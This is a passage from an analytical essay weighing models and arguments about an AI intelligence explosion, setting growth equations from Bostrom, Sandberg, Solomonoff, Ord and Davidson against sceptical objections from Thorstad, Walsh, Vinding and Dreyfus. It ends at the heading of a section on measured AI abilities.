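Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, so the higher it is, the less a given effort achieves. Recalcitrance can rise or fall as the system improves. For example, someone doing a jigsaw puzzle finds the corners and edges easily, slows down in the middle and speeds up again when few gaps remain. Bostrom calls the formula qualitative, because nobody has settled how to measure intelligence, effort or recalcitrance.

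The effort comes from the system itself, from the project that is building it and from the rest of the world. Early on, the system contributes almost nothing. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point at which it starts to contribute more than everyone else combined. Before the crossover, effort may grow because a promising project attracts money and staff. After it, any gain in the system's ability also increases the effort that goes into improving it.

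Bostrom works through two cases. In the simpler one, recalcitrance stays at a constant level k and the system supplies all the effort, so effort equals its intelligence, I. Then dI/dt = I/k, which has the solution I = Ae^(t/k), where A is the starting level of intelligence. This is ordinary exponential growth. The doubling time might be very short, even seconds in some scenarios, but it stays constant, so a feedback loop alone is not enough for strong acceleration.

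In the other case, people outside the system apply a constant effort, c, and the system's capacity, I, doubles every 18 months. Constant effort produces steady doubling only if recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/I, which gives dI/dt = cI. Once the system adds its own effort, the equation becomes dI/dt = (c + I)I. At the crossover I equals c, so the system's contribution doubles total effort. The next three doublings of capacity take 7.5, 4.7 and 2.7 months. Capacity becomes infinite in the equation 18 months after the crossover, though Bostrom expects physical limits to interfere before then.

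Bostrom chose the 18 months to match Moore's law combined with advances in software. But the effort behind Moore's law had been rising, as he noted in 1998. If effort doubled every time capacity doubled, recalcitrance stayed constant, and the loop would produce only exponential growth, as in the simpler case. If effort rose by about 41 per cent with each doubling of capacity, recalcitrance fell by a factor of √2 each time. Past the crossover, growth would then be proportional to I^1.5, which still reaches infinity at a definite date. The outcome therefore depends on how much more research each successive improvement requires, which researchers can try to measure.

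### Reasons to expect low recalcitrance

Bostrom thought recalcitrance might well drop at around the human level, partly because a new system could absorb existing knowledge very quickly. He imagines a program that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at a computer's speed, and masters the Library of Congress within weeks. Another reason is that the system could be run on much more hardware. If the first human-level program ran on a personal computer, a million dollars would buy enough machines to scale it up thousands of times. He calls such unused resources an overhang, meaning that the text or computing power already exists and only the software to exploit it is missing.

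Progress in algorithms is harder to predict. An otherwise finished system might lack a single insight, then leap past the human level once someone found it. Or a system might combine specialised techniques with general reasoning and use whichever gives the better answer. Its general reasoning could improve for years without affecting the results, until it overtook the specialised techniques and overall performance suddenly began to climb.

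Bostrom also quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks people exaggerate the distance between a "village idiot" and Einstein because they compare only humans. On a scale that included mice and chimpanzees, the two would be almost next to each other. A machine that moved steadily up that scale would seem stupid for decades and then pass the whole human range within a month or so. Sandberg models this idea with machine intelligence that rises in a straight line, a + bt, and overtakes a constant human level. People would be astonished, but progress would not have accelerated even in the weak sense.

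The idea of an overhang has held up less well. One reader in *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, asked why a system that could read so fast would not already have read most of the internet on its way to the human level. Another pointed out that overhangs are one-off gains. Developers have since trained language models on enormous collections of text, using some of the largest computer clusters in the world, while the models were still well below the human level at most jobs. Bostrom had allowed that the first human-level machine might come from a large project with expensive supercomputers, which nobody could scale up cheaply. He therefore did not rule out a slow transition lasting decades, but he considered a faster one more likely.

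### One exponent, three kinds of growth

Much of the mathematics in Sandberg's review comes down to a single equation:

X′ = gXᵠ

X is the stock of knowledge or technology, X′ is the amount added per year and g is a constant. The exponent φ measures how much existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ is 1, doubling X doubles the yearly gain. If φ is below 1, the gain less than doubles. If φ is above 1, the gain more than doubles, which economists call increasing returns.

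If X starts at 1 and φ equals 1, the solution is the exponential X = e^(gt). For any other value of φ, dividing both sides by Xᵠ and integrating gives

X = [1 + (1 − φ)gt]^(1/(1 − φ))

When φ is above 1, the expression in square brackets shrinks over time and is raised to a negative power, so X grows. The expression reaches zero at t = 1/((φ − 1)g), when X becomes infinite. The table uses g = 0.35 a year, which means that X doubles about every two years when φ = 1.

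| φ | X after 5 years | X after 10 years | X after 20 years | Each doubling takes | X becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 7.6 | 20 | 41% longer than the last | never |
| 1 | 5.8 | 33 | 1,100 | as long as the last | never |
| 1.1 | 6.8 | 74 | 169,000 | 7% less than the last | after 28.6 years |
| 1.5 | 64 | past infinity | past infinity | 29% less than the last | after 5.7 years |

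With φ at 0.5, growth accelerates only in the weak sense. Sandberg calls it his "most solid finding" that even small increasing returns can produce radical growth, and the rows for 1 and 1.1 show why. The two differ by less than a fifth after five years, which few people would notice in a field as hard to measure as AI, but by a factor of more than 150 after 20 years.

Some economists reject every value of φ except 1. Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen argued in 2007 that values above 1 are ruled out because knowledge cannot become infinite in finite time. They also rejected values below 1, because running the equation backwards leads to a date when knowledge was zero. With φ at 0.5, for example, that date is 5.7 years before the starting date, and they thought it implausible that knowledge began from nothing at a definite moment. Sandberg answers that a model does not have to hold for all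 time. Newton's and Einstein's equations for gravity also contain infinities, and physicists still use them, knowing that they fail near those points. He takes an infinity in a growth model as a sign that something else will take over before growth becomes infinite.

### Kurzweil's second exponential

Kurzweil wanted a model of strong acceleration that did not reach infinity. He began with two quantities, the speed at which technology advances, V, and the world's stock of knowledge, W. Speed is proportional to knowledge (V = c₁W), and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to speed (W′ = c₂V), so both grow exponentially at the rate c₁c₂. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* he calls the link between knowledge and computing power conservative, because independent innovations multiply one another's effects.

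He then let computing resources, N(t), grow exponentially and made the growth of knowledge proportional to them, so that W′ = c₁c₂N(t)W. The growth rate of W then rises exponentially, so W grows as a double exponential. If knowledge initially grows at 35 per cent a year and resources double every five years, W rises about 1,950-fold in a decade, compared with 33-fold if resources stay constant. Doubling times get shorter as long as the equation holds, but W is finite at every date.

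Sandberg objects that N(t) depends only on time. More knowledge should make the economy richer, and a richer economy can pay for more computers. Kurzweil's own verbal statement of his law says that a technology attracts more resources as it becomes more effective, but in his equations the resources grow at the same rate regardless of W. Sandberg argues that any feedback from W to N would bring back the infinity. Even if N grew only as W^0.1, W′ would be proportional to W^1.1, as in the third row of the table.

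"Any" feedback is slightly too strong, as an example in Sandberg's own review shows. Moravec studied the equation X′ = X(1 + log X), in which returns increase very gently. Its solution, e^(eᵗ − 1), is a double exponential that never becomes infinite. Squaring the logarithm makes X reach infinity after about 1.6 units of time. In a discussion with Moravec and Vinge, Kurzweil defended the gentler version with the example of the internet. He thought its value to him grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of users, so a network of n people would be worth about n log n in total. He found it hard to justify an exponent above 1 on theoretical grounds.

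### Solomonoff's artificial computer scientists

An earlier model, in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), included the feedback that Kurzweil left out. Solomonoff considered what would happen once machines could do computer science about as well as people. He wrote c for the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and x for the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1.

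c′ = Rx

(ln x)′ = Ac

The first equation adds artificial computer scientists at a rate that depends on yearly spending, R, and on how much computing the money buys. With R = 1, a year's budget at the starting price pays for machines equal to the whole original community. In the second, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff assumed that the original community doubles x every four years, so A is ln 2 ÷ 4, or 0.173. Combining the equations gives

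c′ = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

For large c the squared term dominates, so the model behaves like Sandberg's equation with φ = 2 and c reaches infinity at a definite date. Solomonoff gives the time to infinity as 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 for R = 0.1 and 21.51 for R = 0.01, and Sandberg repeats these figures. Solving the equation as printed gives about 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4, but the differences are too small to matter. Surprisingly, cutting the budget by 99 per cent makes the wait less than five times as long, because once the machines are numerous, their own research does most to make further machines affordable.

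Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to one human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 such machines would have cost $100 billion. With prices halving every four years, they would cost about $100 million in 2025. He supposed that someone then spent $10 million a year on them, which is the case R = 0.1. By his equation, the community doubles in 5.3 years, reaches ten times its original size after 9.8 years and a hundred times after 10.9, then becomes infinite within another six weeks. He did not believe this last step. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean that the equations are breaking down, and he predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold.

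He thought the critical assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper. His second equation makes this easy by assuming that every halving of the price takes the same amount of research, however many came before.

Solomonoff's machines start work at the human level, whereas Moravec modelled a gradual handover from people to computers. In one version of his model, people contribute a constant amount to the growth of knowledge and computers contribute in proportion to their speed. If people alone would double computer speed every 18 months, then eleven years before the speed becomes infinite, computers contribute less than one per cent as much as people, and the doubling time is still 17.9 months. Two years before, it has dropped to about 11 months. An observer would therefore see a long record of steady doubling whether a feedback loop was about to take over or there was no loop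 at all.

### The condition r > 1

More recent work allows for research getting harder. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, a research note from the organisation Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) use a number called r for the returns to research. For software, r is how many times efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. They count cumulative research because each advance builds on everything before it, so hiring twice as many people does not immediately double the quality of the software.

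Write E for cumulative research and S for algorithmic efficiency. By the definition of r, S is proportional to Eʳ. Now suppose AI does all the research and the stock of computers stays the same. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so the research done per year, E′, is proportional to S. Substituting one into the other gives

E′ = kEʳ

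This is Sandberg's equation with r in place of φ. Growth accelerates strongly if r is above 1, is exponential if r equals 1, and slows if r is below 1.

Counting doublings of cumulative research gives the same answer. Going from two units to four takes twice as much work as going from one to two. If r is 1.2, efficiency has meanwhile risen by a factor of 2^1.2, or 2.3, so 2.3 times as many AI researchers are available, and they finish the second doubling in 13 per cent less time than the first. If r is 0.8, the workforce has grown only 1.74-fold and the second doubling takes 15 per cent longer. Bostrom's explosive case and Solomonoff's equations assume that each doubling of computing power takes the same amount of research as the last, which in effect makes r infinite.

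An r above 1 has this effect only once AI has taken over the research, because better software does not produce more human researchers.

The philosopher Toby Ord reaches the same threshold from standard economics. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

A′ = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The positive number β stands for ideas becoming harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, growth in this model is always slower than exponential. But if the researchers are AI systems, L equals the available compute, C, times the efficiency A, and the equation becomes

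A′ = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

The exponent of A is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β, which means the gain from extra researchers outweighs the growing difficulty. Here r is λ/β. (Ord uses r for the whole exponent, which passes 1 at the same point.) If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2 and the exponent is 1.1. If efficiency began by growing at 35 per cent a year, it would then reach infinity after 28.6 years. If it began by growing ten times as fast, it would take 2.9 years. The returns to research determine whether progress accelerates, but the date at which efficiency would reach infinity depends just as much on how fast AI researchers work at the start.

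Solomonoff would have chosen a λ above 1. In an afterthought to his paper, he wrote that a machine n times as large would be much more than n times as productive in science, because its parts could share everything they knew, while human scientists have to talk to each other.

Davidson and colleagues put r for software at around 1, close to the threshold, but software is only one of their three feedback loops. AI could also design better chips and, with robots, build more of them. According to the note, the r values of loops that work together can be added. Two loops that each have an r of 0.6 would slow down alone, but together they would have an r of 1.2 and speed up. Sandberg describes an older economic model with the same property, in which innovation and capital can grow explosively together although neither could alone.

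### The population that was to become infinite

Davidson and colleagues offer human population as an example of a loop with r above 1. By their rounded figures, the world had 200 million people in the year 0, and the population took 1,100 years to double. The following doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. The economist Michael Kremer's model offers a possible explanation. More people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. If technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people, and everyone lives at subsistence level, then the growth rate of the population L is proportional to L. This makes L′ proportional to L², which is the case φ = 2.

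The solution is a hyperbola, N = C/(T − t), which becomes infinite at time T. In a 1960 paper in *Science*, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted such a curve to past population figures. The paper's title, *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, gives their date for T.

Several later authors also found that a hyperbola fit the historical record well, but the population has not followed the curve since about 1970. A hyperbola with that end date, 13 November 2026, and 3.2 billion people in 1960 gives 8 billion for 2000 and 31 billion for 2020. A little over 8 billion people were alive on the end date.

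The loop failed at the step where wealth leads to more people. Sandberg mentions Sergey Kapitza, who kept the hyperbolic model but removed its infinity by accounting for the limit on how fast people can reproduce. He also mentions Francis Heylighen, who thinks families switched to having fewer children and investing more in each. Either way, nothing in the centuries of data that fitted the curve indicated that this step would fail.

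Sandberg has further doubts about curves fitted to history. Records are fuller for recent times, and recent events seem more dramatic, so change appears to have sped up whether or not it has. People can pick the data points that suit them, even unconsciously, and those who already believe in a singularity are more likely to try curves that contain one. Gerald Hawkins derived an end date of 2053 from five great shifts in human thought. Theodore Modis collected turning points in evolution and history and concluded that the growth of complexity was about to slow, but Kurzweil plotted the same data and concluded that the rate of major change was doubling every decade. In his 2011 abstract, Sandberg calls the usefulness of forecasts based on such fits "debatable".

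The economist Robin Hanson examined estimates of world output over two million years and found that a series of steady exponentials fitted them better than a hyperbola. Output doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting era, every 909 years in the farming era and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. On this reading, the growth rate has risen sharply twice and otherwise stayed roughly constant.

### Copies of a mind

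Unlike the families in the population model, a company that wants another AI researcher can copy an existing one. Solomonoff noted in 1985 that training the first very intelligent machine would cost a great deal, but training the next would cost very little because the first machine's memory could be transferred to it. On this basis, Sandberg also concludes that extremely rapid growth is likely if minds become fairly cheap to copy, whether they are AI programs or simulations of human brains.

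He relies here on Hanson's economic models. In one of them, computers at first complement human workers, as a spreadsheet complements an accountant. As computers get cheaper, some become able to replace people, and wages fall with computer prices. The economy then grows at least ten times faster and doubles within months, largely because factories can build machine workers to meet demand, while human workers take years to grow up. Hanson did not assume that economic growth speeds up technical progress, though that assumption would have made the change even faster. The model requires a great many machines, but they don't have to be more intelligent than people.

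Copying therefore supports a jump in the growth rate better than it supports Good's explosion of intelligence. Sandberg found a "notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur". He thought this might be the most important problem in the field, and the hardest, because solving it seems to require some understanding of how superhuman minds would work.

Ord considers the gap still open in 2026. He writes that when A stands for efficiency, the equations describe a "labour explosion", in which more and more AI researchers of the same quality work on the problem. He regards this as something like a lower bound, since the researchers could also try to make themselves more intelligent. But an unlimited number of researchers would not necessarily achieve unlimited ability. Much recent progress in AI has come from training systems on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and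 Ord suspects that performance may level off on tasks where no such check exists.

### How long one round takes

The equations so far assume that every improvement takes effect immediately. In practice, someone has to design, build and train the next system before it can contribute. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, even one second, only a limited number of rounds fit before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so A can't become infinite by that date, whatever the exponent. The equation X′ = X² reaches infinity in finite time when growth is continuous, but in rounds of fixed length it produces a double exponential, which is enormously fast but always finite.

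Progress could become infinite in a finite time only if the rounds of improvement shrank towards zero quickly enough, for example if each took half as long as the last. Ord doubts that real rounds could shrink like this. An AI system can rewrite the instructions and tools around a model in seconds, but he thinks such changes would soon stop helping if the model stayed the same. Training a better model takes months, and replacing the machines that print today's chips could take decades.

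Strong acceleration doesn't require progress to become infinite, and Ord thinks a temporary period of it is quite plausible. Progress would begin as an exponential at the speed of human research. As AI took over more of the work, rounds would get shorter and the growth rate would climb. Strong acceleration would end when rounds could get no shorter. Progress would then follow a much steeper exponential and eventually level off. Even without further acceleration, research at ten times the human pace would fit a decade of progress into every year.

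Observers could not tell from the early data how far the acceleration would go, because that depends on returns at levels of ability no AI system has reached. Ord still counts measured returns as evidence, but he would add direct information about the rounds. He suggests that governments might require leading developers to report their generation times, especially for the two main stages of training.

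## The argument that progress will slow down

Nearly everyone in this debate, including Ord and Sandberg, expects AI progress to level off eventually. The sceptics expect this to happen before machines are far more capable than people. Some base their view on the shape of growth curves, and others on the rising cost of research. Hubert Dreyfus went further and doubted that AI was progressing towards intelligence at all.

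### Logistic growth

A quantity that grows towards a ceiling often follows the logistic equation, which Sandberg applies to knowledge. If the universe holds only a finite amount worth knowing, K, then the more people have found out, the harder the rest is to find. Knowledge, X, then grows as

X′ = gX(1 − X/K)

The constant g is the growth rate at the start, and the bracket is the share of K that nobody has discovered yet. While X is a thousandth of K, the bracket is 0.999 and growth is almost exactly exponential. When X reaches half of K, the growth rate has halved and the yearly gain is at its largest, and after that each year adds less than the one before. The curve looks like a stretched S, and writers on AI often call it a sigmoid.

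The table follows a quantity that starts at 1 and at first doubles every year.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 256 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 4,079 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,728 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 | 511,856 |

Few measurements in AI are precise enough to distinguish 31 from 32, so five years of data would not show a researcher which column progress was following. Raising the ceiling a thousandfold delays the slowdown by only ten years.

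The growth rate in this equation falls from the start, so a logistic curve accelerates only in the weak sense, and only up to the halfway point. If researchers found that AI's growth rate was rising, a single logistic curve could not explain it.

A succession of technologies could keep progress accelerating even if each one levels off. François Meyer and Jacques Vallée, whose work Sandberg reviews, argued in the 1970s that power, speed and typesetting had all improved faster than exponentially, although each individual technology followed a small logistic curve. The blogger Scott Alexander gives a similar example in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay from May 2026. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engine, from propellers to ramjets, each taking over when the one before had reached its limit. But the record then stuck at about 3,500 kilometres an hour, because nobody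 wanted to pay for the next technology. Strong acceleration also depends on how quickly new technologies arrive. In a model of growing cities that Sandberg describes, each wave of innovation postpones a collapse, and the next wave has to arrive sooner than the last.

A team from the Wharton business school applied the logistic argument to AI itself in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026). They used data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems and measures their time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR had fitted an exponential curve to the results. The team instead fitted two S-shaped curves, one for the basic language models and one for "reasoning", the ability of newer models to work through a problem in steps before answering. They estimated that the first curve passed its turning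 point just after the first reasoning model came out in September 2024, and that the second would soon pass its own, after which abilities would plateau.

In their model, a new method started a new curve at about the time the old one began to bend, which gives some reason to doubt their forecast. They concede that the model has more parameters than METR's exponential, which makes a close fit easier. Alexander puts their forecast at the top of a list of sigmoid curves that levelled out too early, because the next AI model did better than the curve allowed. His other examples are solar power, where forecasters kept expecting growth to level out, and falling birth rates.

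Alexander suggests that anyone who does not understand what drives a trend should expect it to last about as long again as it already has. Counting from 2019, the AI trend would be expected to last another seven years, with a 22 per cent chance of a break within two. The estimate depends on the starting date. Counting from the first reasoning model, the trend was 20 months old when he wrote, and the same formula gives a chance above one half of a break within two years.

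### Rescher's law and the complexity brake

Research can also slow down without reaching a limit. Rescher's law, named after the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, holds that the number of first-rate findings in a science is proportional to the logarithm of the total investment. If raising the total from $1 billion to $10 billion produces ten first-rate findings, the next ten cost another $90 billion, and the ten after that $900 billion. Spending must therefore grow exponentially to produce first-rate findings at a constant rate. The number of second-rate findings may grow as fast as investment, and Sandberg notes that they can still be useful.

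How much this slows progress depends on how much each first-rate finding improves algorithmic efficiency. If each one doubled it, ten would multiply it by about a thousand, and a slow, steady rate of findings would produce exponential progress. The number of findings per doubling of investment, about three in the example, would then equal r, the returns to research. Rescher's law is therefore compatible with strong acceleration once AI does the research, provided that each finding improves efficiency enough.

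Toby Walsh, who made the remark about the fast-thinking dog, gives a gloomier version in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He argues that AI systems have tended to improve quickly at first and then get stuck. If each gain were half the last, a machine could improve itself forever without its total gain ever reaching twice the first. Each discovery may also be harder than the one before, which Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, called the "complexity brake". If the difficulty rises faster than AI improves, progress could slow even while AI improves exponentially.

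However, shrinking gains can still add up to an unlimited total. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord considers gains of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, whose total eventually exceeds any limit. If the rounds also shorten fast enough, ability becomes infinite in a finite time. But a machine would need about 270 million such rounds to gain 20 units, so Walsh's point still holds in practice.

### Thorstad's objections to the singularity hypothesis

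The most systematic sceptic is David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues against the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above the average human's. Someone could accept all his arguments and still expect decades of rapid progress. He grants, for the sake of argument, that "general intelligence" is a meaningful term and that AI may come close to the human level.

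**The burden of proof.** Sustained growth of this kind would be extraordinary, so Thorstad wants extraordinary evidence for it, and he does not think the philosophers have supplied any. David Chalmers, for instance, argued that more intelligent designers always produce proportionately more intelligent systems. His example was Alan Turing, whose modest lead over the average person let him design a computer when the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one data point from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer.

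The reply to Chalmers is convincing. It is less clear whether strong acceleration is extraordinary in itself, because Hanson estimates that the growth rate of the world economy has jumped by a large factor twice in two million years. Two jumps are little evidence, but they make a third less implausible.

**Good ideas become harder to find.** Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it. The easiest fish are caught first, and each later catch tends to take longer. In the United States, a billion dollars of pharmaceutical research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s.

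His main evidence for computing comes from the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. In 2020 they published estimates of research productivity, the progress that a given amount of research produces. In semiconductors it fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, halving roughly every ten years. Moore's law continued only because the industry put in about 18 times as much research to get the same percentage growth.

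The same figures are much less discouraging when expressed as r. At one doubling every two years, chips doubled in capacity about 21 times over those 43 years, while research effort doubled a little more than four times. If cumulative research grew at the same pace as yearly research, each doubling of it produced about five doublings of capacity. That puts r at about 5, far above the threshold of 1. A feedback loop is therefore possible even if productivity per researcher falls steeply, as long as better chips also lead to more researchers. So far the industry has had to hire those researchers instead, and it cannot keep multiplying their number by 18.

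AI could supply the extra researchers. Thorstad answers that ideas get harder to find no matter who is looking for them. That is true, but the number of researchers also matters, and r measures whether that number grows faster than ideas get harder to find.

A second doubt is whether copies of an AI researcher would contribute as much as additional human researchers. In July 2025 the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini presented *Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to Thorstad that he had written with Tom Davidson of Forethought. In their model, doubling effective compute doubles the number of AI researchers by default. One reader objected that an identical copy adds less than a second human researcher, who brings different ideas and training. Kirk-Giannini replied that ordinary hiring also has diminishing returns, because a company that keeps recruiting has to accept weaker candidates,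 while copies of one brilliant engineer could retrain and develop their own ideas. The reader answered that many copies would still share the same blind spots and would lead a software company into groupthink. This dispute is about the value of λ, the exponent in Ord's equation that allows for duplicated work, and a thought experiment cannot determine that value.

**Bottlenecks.** A process can run no faster than its slowest step allows. If nine tenths of the work became instantaneous and the last tenth took as long as before, the whole process would run only ten times faster. Thorstad takes this argument from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. He expects it to apply to AI because better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and nobody can make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight. The compute that AI researchers need for experiments could be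 another bottleneck.

Bottlenecks limit how far research can speed up, but a tenfold speed-up would still be enormous. Researchers can also sometimes bypass the slow step. The fast Fourier transform, for example, saved so much calculation because it replaced the old procedure altogether. Thorstad's argument is strong against the claim that growth will run to infinity within months, but much weaker against the claim that progress will accelerate strongly for a few years.

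**Physical constraints.** Thorstad says the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Circuits packed this densely are hard to cool, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. He reports that many forecasters expected Moore's law to end within the decade and that most of the others thought it had already ended.

Sandberg estimates that computers are about 100,000 times slower than ordinary matter permits. This is consistent with Thorstad's argument, which is about what engineers can do with the present design rather than what physics allows. Thorstad accepts that engineers may find a way round an obstacle, but he expects growth to slow while they look for it. Whether growth slows depends partly on how much developers can gain by buying more chips of the existing kind.

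**Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power.** The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. Thorstad doubts anyone wants to call computers 33 million times more intelligent as a result. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who in 2022 examined chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In all five, computing power had grown exponentially, while performance had grown only linearly.

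In chess, whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the scale. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as that opponent when they play each other. A program that gains 400 Elo points every few years improves linearly in rating but exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent.

Thorstad's case against Bostrom also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Thorstad is right that Bostrom wrongly assumed constant effort behind Moore's law. But chip capacity rose about three-million-fold while effort rose 18-fold, so the effort behind each added unit of capacity fell by a factor of more than 100,000. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance fell almost as fast as he supposed. It rose only if intelligence increases far more slowly than capacity, for example as the logarithm of capacity.

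Thorstad challenged his opponents to name a measure of intelligence that shows consistent exponential growth, and wrote that nobody had produced a plausible one. METR published its chart of time horizons in March 2025, a year after the journal accepted his paper. The chart is at least a candidate, although *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) questions how well it measures ability.

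### Growth rates that have already fallen

Thorstad mostly argues that growth will slow, while the writer Magnus Vinding argues that growth in computing has already slowed. The world's fastest supercomputers began improving more slowly some time between 2010 and 2015, and they ended up about a tenth as powerful as the trend from 1993 to 2013 had implied. Progress has also slowed in processor clock speeds, hard-drive storage costs and calculations per unit of energy. By Vinding's reading, even the compute used for the largest AI models has grown more slowly since about 2018, despite rising investment.

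Vinding sees the same pattern in the world economy, which grew by more than 5 per cent a year in the 1960s and by about 3 per cent in the 2010s. Over that period computers far surpassed people at calculation and took on a growing share of scientific work. He argues that growth should have sped up if human thinking were the main bottleneck in technology. He concludes that it is one bottleneck among many, along with energy and manufacturing. He puts the chance that self-improving AI will ever make the economy double in less than a year below 20 per cent.

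These figures are a problem for Kurzweil's expectation that the doubling times of computing would keep shrinking, and the storage figure bears directly on Müller's list of causes. They are less of a problem for weak acceleration. The world economy has doubled about three times since 1960, so growth of 3 per cent now adds over four times as much each year as 5.5 per cent did then. Vinding himself distinguishes between the rate of growth and the amount it adds.

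AI also kept advancing when improvements in components slowed. Clock speeds rose little in the 2010s, but machine learning progressed rapidly because developers ran many processors in parallel and spent far more on them. Spending cannot grow faster than the economy for long, so this approach has a limit.

Economic growth may also have slowed because population growth fell, and with it the growth in the number of people who could have ideas. On this view, AI systems that do research would restore the feedback loop between ideas and economic growth, and growth could speed up again. Vinding calls this by far the most plausible route to a growth explosion, but he doubts it will happen, partly because the AI systems would need an explosion in hardware to run on.

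### Dreyfus and the first step

Dreyfus did not accept the premise behind all these objections, that AI has been making progress towards intelligence. His ape in the tree illustrates what he called the first-step fallacy, an idea he credited to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to see a machine succeed at something simple and assume that more of the same method will achieve the rest, when there may be an obstacle that no amount of it can overcome.

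He could draw good examples from the early history of AI. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40.

Still, a computer did beat the champion. When the goal is a definite task, researchers can see how far they have left to go, and a long series of measured gains is better evidence than one early success. Dreyfus's warning has more force when the goal is general intelligence, because nobody can describe the last step. It also applies to any argument that treats rising scores on a test as a measure of how fast AI is approaching the human mind.

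Müller and Bostrom invited Dreyfus to take part in their survey because he had been a keynote speaker at a conference Müller organised in 2011. He refused, calling the questionnaire biased and a waste of time, and wrote that it showed "no understanding of the failure of all work in AI". Müller and Bostrom printed his answer because a survey that sceptics refuse to take will make experts look more optimistic than they are. Only 170 of the 549 people invited replied.

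To test whether the experts who hadn't responded were more sceptical, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random and pressed them by email, and three answered. Two, from the list of the most-cited AI researchers, expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than the average for their group. The third expected it earlier than the mean for his or her group but later than the median. Müller and Bostrom found no sign of greater scepticism, but with only three answers, the check was unlikely to find one.

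### Objections older than the evidence

Except for the Wharton forecast, the sceptical case predates the AI systems of 2025 and 2026. Dreyfus died in 2017. The semiconductor figures from Bloom and his co-authors stop in 2014, and Walsh's paper is from 2016. Vinding last revised his argument in September 2024.

Thorstad's paper came out in May 2024, but he was already writing it in about 2021. He defended it in October 2025 on the podcast Into AI Safety, in the episode *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*. He knew that other researchers had built models to challenge his argument, but he had not changed his mind. He was particularly critical of the "weak singularity hypothesis", which he called backpedalling. It holds that AI will become very capable, but without its growth accelerating and without leaving people orders of magnitude behind. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson defend both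 the original hypothesis and the weak one, which they consider nearly as worrying and much easier to support.

Thorstad is right that it is a different claim, and evidence for it does not support Good's or Bostrom's claims. But his objections are weakest against it. He declined to make his own forecast. He said that sceptics, too, had embarrassed themselves by announcing that AI would never do something that it then did six months later.

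### Where the positions part

The two sides disagree on four points that evidence can help to settle.

1. **Whether abilities are improving faster.** A single logistic curve implies a falling growth rate, and an intelligence explosion implies a rising one. A steady rate would fit the early part of the first and the years before the second.
2. **Whether inputs can keep growing.** Sceptics expect shortages of power, chips, data or money to end the growth that has driven AI since 2010. Their opponents expect developers to find substitutes, as they did when clock speeds stalled.
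3. **Whether AI speeds up its own research.** If it does, falling productivity per researcher matters less. If experiments, factories or a lack of good ideas hold it back, more AI researchers will bring little.
4. **How much weight expert opinion deserves.** Dreyfus thought a survey on the subject was worthless. From the opposite side, *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a forum post from 2026, recommends giving expert panels less weight than the trends in test results and revenue, on the ground that the panellists have not thought much about AI's effect on growth. Müller and Bostrom claimed only to have gauged what experts believed.

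## Whether measured AI abilities have been improving faster

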